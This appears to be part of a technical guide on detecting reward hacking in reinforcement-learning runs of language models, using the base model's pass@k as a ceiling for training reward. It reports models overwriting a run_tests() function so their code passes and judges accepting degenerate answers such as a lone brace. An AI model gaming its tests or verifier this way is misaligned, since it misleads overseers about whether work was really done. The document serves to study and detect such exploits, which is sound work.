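If the model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning with probability g, and the judge approves flawed reasoning with probability a, the guess rate falls only to g × a. With enough tries, some guesses still get through. The table shows pass@k from guesses alone when g = 0.01:

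| Flawed solutions the judge approves | Remaining guess rate | Pass@256 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no judge) | 0.01 | 92% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.009 | 90% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.001 | 23% | 64% |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 3% | 10% |

Wen and colleagues point out that requiring several independent approvals lowers the false-approval rate exponentially. Three approvals would cut a rate of 10% to 0.1%. But a judge's verdicts on the same solution aren't independent. In the audit, V4-Flash unanimously approved 6.4% of the solutions with a wrong final answer and approved 47% at least once. If each verdict had the same independent chance of approval, a unanimous rate of 6.4% would imply that 78% were approved at least once. The judge evidently repeats its mistakes on some solutions. Requiring unanimity also rejects real solutions. R1-distill unanimously approved only 36% of the undamaged ones.

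Judging a correct solution three times took 10,000 to 24,000 tokens, and in the main comparison this nearly doubled the text generated. On tasks with open answers, a team can save most of these tokens by checking only the prompts with few accepted rollouts, where the verdicts affect the estimate most. These prompts are also the best to read by hand.

### Verifier errors inflate the ceiling like guesses

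Some verifiers accept wrong outputs. The tests for a programming task may not cover every case, or the model's code may interfere with the tests. If a rollout has probability f of being wrong but accepted, these false positives inflate pass@k exactly as a guess rate of f would.

More sampling can't reduce f. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that when a system samples programs until one passes the unit tests, false acceptances limit its accuracy however much compute it uses. Wrong programs can pass the tests in HumanEval and MBPP, for example, because those tests have limited coverage.

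The verifier's own records can't reveal f either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing two cases with the same model and verifier, one where every accepted output is correct and one where some are wrong. The verifier gives the same marks in both cases, so the training records have the same distribution, and any error detector based on them raises a flag equally often in both. Detecting the errors takes outside information, such as a person's check of some accepted outputs or a better set of tests.

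Even a tiny f matters at large k. In one environment built from LeetCode programming problems, the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, and the model can write its own function of that name to replace the real one. Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited this loophole or tried to in 0.09% of rollouts. If the verifier accepted all of these rollouts and they were spread evenly over the prompts, they alone would give

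pass@1024 = 1 − (1 − 0.0009)^1024 ≈ 0.60

At k = 256 the figure is 0.21. Both figures are upper limits, because some attempts fail and others may cluster on a few prompts. If all the attempts fell on 1% of the prompts, they could raise the ceiling by at most one percentage point.

#### A stricter verifier for the ceiling

The team should score the base model's rollouts with a stricter verifier than the one that supplies the reward, such as a larger set of hidden tests that the model's code can't alter. If the reward verifier accepts an exploit during training, it also accepts the same exploit in the base model's rollouts. This raises the estimated ceiling, so reward earned through the exploit might stay below it and go unnoticed. The team can reuse its saved rollouts, but someone has to write the extra tests.

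In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) label rollouts in the LeetCode environment by running each solution against the full test suite and examining any `run_tests()` function that the model wrote. They label the rollout a hack if that function passes a placeholder solution that always returns 0, rejects the reference solution or checks less than the full suite. This catches attempted hacks even when the solution is correct.

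The training reward includes lucky guesses, which a strict ceiling excludes. In the earlier example of a base model that solves 40% of its four-option questions and guesses the rest, the expected reward is 0.55 even without any exploit, while the strict ceiling is 0.40. The team can allow for this by adding the expected reward from one guess per unsolved question, 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, which raises the ceiling to 0.55. If the answers are instead 1,000 equally likely integers, the allowance is at most 0.001.

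### Measuring exploits that are rare before training

The rollouts drawn to estimate the ceiling are often numerous enough to measure f directly. At a rate of 0.09%, a set of 512,000 rollouts would contain about 460 attempts at the exploit. If the stricter verifier finds none, the overall rate is probably below 1 in 170,000.

When the verifier is a language model, a team can measure f in two parts, the rate at which the model produces a degenerate answer and the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied these two numbers for 14 kinds of degenerate answer that some judges accept, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". One judge accepted the brace on 63% of problems, while another accepted each pattern on at most 0.4%. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from their original model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct,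 matched any of the patterns, and training the unmodified model led to no exploitation within 300 steps.

Before the main training runs, the model was fine-tuned to produce the patterns more often so that exploitation could be studied. Exploitation then occurred in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take hold had the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted that pattern in only six. No pattern that initially earned fewer than 1.92 rewards per 256 rollouts took hold in these runs. If false acceptances at that rate were spread evenly over prompts, they would by themselves give a pass@256 of 85%, so a ceiling measured with the same judge would be too high to expose the exploit.

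A low initial rate of hacking doesn't guarantee a safe run. Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial rate than another could take longer before half its rollouts were hacks. The learning rate and the order of the prompts also affected the timing, and drawing more rollouts per prompt could make this happen sooner.

Estimating the rate of exploits much rarer than 1 in 100,000 requires other methods. Importance sampling draws outputs from a model altered to produce the exploits more often, then weights each output by how likely the original model was to produce it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this to harmful outputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) instead samples from the original model and shifts the budget during generation towards promising partial outputs.

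Importance sampling can fail badly if the altered model exploits the task differently from the original. EleutherAI tested it in 2026 on programming problems with known loopholes, using a subject model that was gradually learning exploits through supervised fine-tuning. At the first checkpoint, about 10,000 ordinary attempts contained two exploits, and importance sampling underestimated the rate by a factor of about 100,000. The exploit appeared explicitly in the altered model's reasoning from the start, but most of the subject model's early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code. At one early checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". Searching the base model's rollouts for suspicious reasoning would miss exploits like these, but a stricter verifier can still catch them.

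## Comparing training reward with the estimated ceiling

A training log seldom contains a number that a team can set directly against the ceiling. The logged reward may include bonuses, leave out some prompts or swing widely from step to step. The comparison therefore starts with some bookkeeping:

1. Turn the reward into a success rate by removing bonuses and penalties and rescaling it so that an accepted rollout counts as 1.
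2. Estimate the ceiling on the same prompts that the run uses.
3. Add back any prompts that a filter removed from the training batches.
4. Average the success rate over a full pass through the training set.
5. Compare this average with the upper confidence limit of the ceiling.

### Making the two numbers comparable

In their LeetCode environment, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, pay 3.0 for a program that passes every test and 0.5 for code that compiles. The success rate is therefore

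(mean reward − 0.5 × share of rollouts that compile) ÷ 3

If all rollouts compile, a mean reward of 1.55 corresponds to a success rate of 35%, not the 44% obtained by dividing 1.55 by the maximum reward of 3.5. The environment also has a variant in which reward is proportional to the number of tests passed. There, the team has to count full passes separately, because a program that passes only some of the tests earns reward without solving the problem.

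Filtering problems before training also affects the ceiling. Wong and colleagues dropped the problems that the model solved in all 16 trial rollouts. A ceiling measured on the unfiltered set would include those easy problems and be too high. Other teams drop problems that the base model never solved. They need fresh rollouts to estimate the ceiling, because every remaining problem has at least one success in the old rollouts, which makes pass@n 100%.

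Some algorithms also filter during training. DAPO, as Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) explain in *Flat-RLVR*, discards groups of rollouts that are all right or all wrong. If the log covers only the groups that remain, a prompt with success probability p and group size G enters it with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, and its average success rate there is

(p − p^G) ÷ (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

For a set of prompts, the top and bottom of this fraction have to be averaged separately. The result can be far too high or far too low, as two training sets show for groups of eight:

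| Success probabilities, half the prompts each | True success rate | Success rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.01 | 48% | 72% |
| 0.99 and 0.30 | 65% | 36% |

The first set could cause a false alarm, and the second could hide an exploit. The simplest remedy is to log the success rate before filtering. If the log has only the number of discarded groups of each kind, the team can add them back, counting all-correct groups as 1 and all-incorrect groups as 0. If the log has neither, the team can estimate the success rate by sampling from a saved checkpoint on a random selection of training prompts.

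Averaging reward over a full pass through the training set matters because a single step covers few prompts. Wong and colleagues used 16 prompts per step, so if success probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts, the average reward for one step has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Their training set has 992 problems, so a full pass takes 62 steps. An average over 62 steps is slow to show a sudden change, and testing a checkpoint on many prompts shows it sooner.

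The estimated ceiling also has a margin of error. In the earlier example of a fully sampled training set, the ceiling was 63% with a standard error of 0.4 points, so its one-sided 95% upper limit is 63.7%. When the reward is barely above that limit, the reward's sampling error also matters, and the team should use the standard error of the difference. With repeated checks, the reward will eventually exceed the limit by chance, so the team should act on a small excess only if it persists for a second pass.

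### Why an average below the ceiling can hide hacking

For each prompt, the current success rate is either above or below the base model's pass@k. The gap between the two averages is

reward − ceiling = average excess − average shortfall

where the excess counts only prompts above their own pass@k and the shortfall only those below it. Honest runs have a large shortfall, since they usually finish far below the ceiling. An exploit can add reward up to the size of that shortfall before the average reaches the ceiling.

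The table applies this to the earlier training set, which has a ceiling of 63%, with prompts sorted by the results of 256 base rollouts each. The success rates after training are invented. In the last column, the trained model uses an exploit in half of its attempts at the prompts that the base model never solved.

| Base model's results | Share of prompts | Honest run | Run with an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
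| Solved often | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Solved rarely | 23% | 25% | 25% |
| Never solved | 37% | 2% | 51% |
| All prompts | 100% | 42% | 61% |

Both averages are below 63%, but the success rates on the never-solved prompts are 2% and 51%.

The limit for the never-solved group isn't zero. Some of these prompts have a small chance of success and were merely unlucky in the first 256 rollouts. With this mix, another 256 base rollouts would solve about 12% of them. The per-prompt check should therefore work as follows:

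1. Before training, sort the prompts by their number of base successes.
2. Draw k fresh base rollouts for each never-solved prompt. The share with at least one success is the ceiling for that group.
3. During training, track the success rate of each group separately.
4. If the never-solved group exceeds its ceiling, read the rollouts for the prompts in it that earn the most reward.

The fresh rollouts for 370 of 1,000 prompts would number about 95,000, compared with 256,000 for the original estimate.

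The idealized formula for reinforcement learning roughly predicts how fast a prompt's success rate can rise without reward hacking. Training that raises other prompts from 10% to 50% should raise a prompt with no success in 256 base rollouts to about 10% at most. To reach 90%, its odds of success, p/(1 − p), would have to grow more than 700-fold, compared with 9-fold for the others. Real training is less uniform, and a hard prompt can improve quickly once the strategy it needs becomes common, so a jump to 90% is a reason to read the rollouts but doesn't prove hacking.

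Exploits that bypass the tests also make success rates on easy and hard problems converge, because they work equally well on both. In a run without exploits, problems that were hard for the base model should mostly remain harder than the others.

A per-prompt check can still miss an exploit on problems that the base model often solves. If the trained model bypasses the tests instead of solving these problems, its reward barely changes. Detecting this exploit requires a stricter verifier.

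### A LeetCode run with a known exploit

The run_tests() loophole described earlier provides a test case because the rollouts that really solved the problem are also known. In the first runs, from December 2025, Qwen3-4B trained for 200 steps with 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. In every run, the model learned to replace the tests with its own function, usually within 80 to 100 steps. It counted as having learned this when hacks outnumbered correct solutions in a training step.

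After training, the model hacked in 79% of its attempts at test problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but also replaced the tests. A control model trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time and was much more accurate on test problems than the base model.

These experiments did not measure the base model's coverage. Wong and colleagues report an "average pass@16" of 20% for the training problems, but this must be the average success rate over 16 rollouts. With 16 rollouts, pass@16 is either 0 or 1 for each problem. They removed the problems that scored 100%, so if the figure were coverage, the average over the remaining problems would be zero.

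An average success rate of 20% leaves coverage almost unknown. It amounts to 3.2 successes per problem, and no remaining problem can have more than 15. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries could therefore be anywhere from 21% to 100%. To work through the comparison, suppose that the problems have this mix of success probabilities, which is an assumption chosen to match the 20%:

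| Share of problems (assumed) | Success probability (assumed) | Pass@52 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.8 | 100% |
| 15% | 0.4 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 99.6% |
| 15% | 0.01 | 41% |
| 35% | 0 | 0% |
| Whole set | 0.20 | 56% |

The run drew 51,200 rollouts for 992 problems, or about 52 per problem, so k is set to 52. A real estimate should also match the run's sampling settings, which in the later 400-step version were temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, a limit of 1,536 tokens and no separate reasoning. At this k, exploits among the base model's own rollouts would raise the ceiling by at most about two points.

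The comparison would have exposed the hacking, but late. If the model behaved on the training problems as it did on the test problems, at least 93% of its rollouts earned the reward, far above the assumed ceiling of 56%. In the later version, however, the model was solving about 35% of the training problems when hacking began. If it kept solving 35% of the problems it attempted honestly, the average reward would pass 56% only when hacks made up about a third of all rollouts. Hacks would outnumber correct solutions earlier, at about a quarter of rollouts.

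The per-prompt check could have worked much sooner. With the assumed mix, the base model would fail all 104 rollouts (twice k) on about 40% of the problems. Ten training steps include roughly 1,000 rollouts on these problems. About one of those rollouts would succeed at the base model's success rate, and perhaps seven would if training had raised the success rate on the 1% problems to 5%. If the model hacked in 5% of its rollouts, about 50 would earn the reward, while the average reward over all problems would have risen by only about 3 points.

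The team would have to compare these rollouts with the base model's rather than with earlier ones from the same run, because the average problem had come up only 1.6 times by step 100.

The control run is a better reference than any ceiling because it shows how much reward the model earns when trained without the loophole. But a team can set up such a run only if it already knows which loophole to remove.

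### How strongly a breach points to hacking

Reward above the ceiling is good evidence of hacking only if honest runs rarely exceed it. Two large experiments support a link between base coverage and training results. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* compared versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B that were fine-tuned differently before reinforcement learning. Pass@64 predicted their final ranking better than pass@1, which had correlations of only 0.69 to 0.78. A straight line fitted to half of the versions explained 92% (Llama) and 98% (Mistral) of the variation in the other half when the versions differed in their fine-tuning data. It explained only 57% for Mistral when they differed in the amount of data and the number of passes through it.

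In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it.

Both papers measured performance on mathematics benchmarks rather than training prompts, and a good predictor isn't necessarily an upper limit. Yue and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They compared models on the training problems, and every trained model finished well below the base model's pass@256.

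Another result from Bansal and colleagues seems to count against the ceiling. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained checkpoints, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K, whereas after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. One early pretrained checkpoint went from a pass@1 of about 2% to about 18%. A model with an average success probability of 2% can't have a pass@k above 1 − 0.98^k, so this run would have exceeded any ceiling with k below 10. This is a reason not to use a small k, but it doesn't show that honest training would exceed a ceiling at k = 256.

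The best-known counterexample involves agents. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. On 100 test questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the trained agent's pass@64 was 0.81 and the base model's was 0.77. The trained agent solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur 22% of the time.

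Questions with two independent searches also had five gains and one loss. Together the two sets have ten gains and two losses, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time by chance. This is moderate evidence that training increased the agent's coverage. Mathematics problems unrelated to the training had three gains and three losses, which shows how much the results of 64 tries can vary.

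Even a real increase in coverage wouldn't mean that reward had exceeded the ceiling, because reward depends on single-try accuracy. On the dependent searches, the trained agent's pass@1 was 33.5%, slightly below the base model's 36.3% and less than half of its pass@64. Flat-RLVR changes the training update to keep the model's solutions varied. Kim and colleagues report that it improves pass@256 on mathematics while preserving single-try accuracy, so that gain wouldn't raise reward either.

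There is also no firm evidence that training generally reduces coverage. Yang retested four published crossings, and none remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A team therefore can't dismiss a trained model's new solutions by assuming that reinforcement learning only narrows what a model can do. Yang's simulations also suggest that 100 questions are far too few to establish a difference of a few points in either direction.

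A stronger counterexample would be a run that reliably learned many tasks the base model never solved, although zero successes can't prove that a task was impossible for the base model. A model can learn such tasks without hacking the reward through partial credit, as well as through the carry-over between prompts described earlier. If the reward depends on the share of tests passed, GRPO can learn from a group in which no program passes them all, so the model can improve on a problem before solving it once. Reward above the estimated ceiling is therefore weaker evidence of hacking in runs with partial credit.

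How strongly a reward above the ceiling indicates hacking also depends on how common hacking is. Every unmonitored run in the standard LeetCode environment ended in hacking, but EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many reinforcement learning set-ups in which models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits.

Suppose that 10% of runs contain a serious exploit and that 80% of those breach the ceiling. If 5% of the runs without an exploit also breach it, 64% of breaches come from runs with one. If 20% do, the share falls to 31%. These rates are invented, and the experiments above don't provide real ones. A large breach of a carefully measured ceiling is stronger evidence of an exploit than these percentages suggest, because most other causes produce small breaches or disappear when the team corrects the measurement.

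### What to inspect after a breach

The order of the checks matters because the early ones are cheap and a fault in them would invalidate the later ones.

1. **Measurement faults.** Recalculate the success rate without bonuses and filters. Confirm that the base and training rollouts used the same prompts, verifier version, temperature, top-p and token limit. Then run the base model and the current checkpoint side by side on a few hundred training prompts. If the base model's pass@1 differs from the original measurement by more than sampling error, the ceiling needs a new estimate.

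2. **Format gains.** Split the breach as described earlier, using the tolerant parser and the well-prompted ceiling. If the breach disappears, better formatting or fewer truncated answers can explain it. Hacking may still be present below the ceiling, so the per-prompt results are worth checking anyway.

3. **Exploits.** Start with the never-solved prompts that now earn the most reward, and score their rollouts with a stricter verifier. EleutherAI tracks the difference between the rewards from a secure and an insecure verifier throughout training, which also shows when the hacking began.

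The size of that difference matters. In *hacktrace* (2026), a study of reward hacking in code generation, seven of ten runs without the paper's penalty ended in hacking. Their programs passed the visible tests on 90% to 100% of problems but passed all the tests on only 1.7%. Two runs with the penalty, which the paper classes as honest, still had gaps of 17 and 18 points between these two rates. Visible tests can miss ordinary bugs, so someone has to read the failing programs to tell a mistake from an exploit.

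4. **New ability.** Consider this explanation only for rollouts that pass the stricter verifier. Test the model on new problems of the same kind, since memorised answers won't help there. Then give the base model several times more tries at the prompts behind the breach, using its best prompt and a longer token limit. If it now solves them, k was too small and training made rare solutions reliable. If it still fails while the trained model solves both these prompts and similar new ones by valid methods, new ability is the best explanation.
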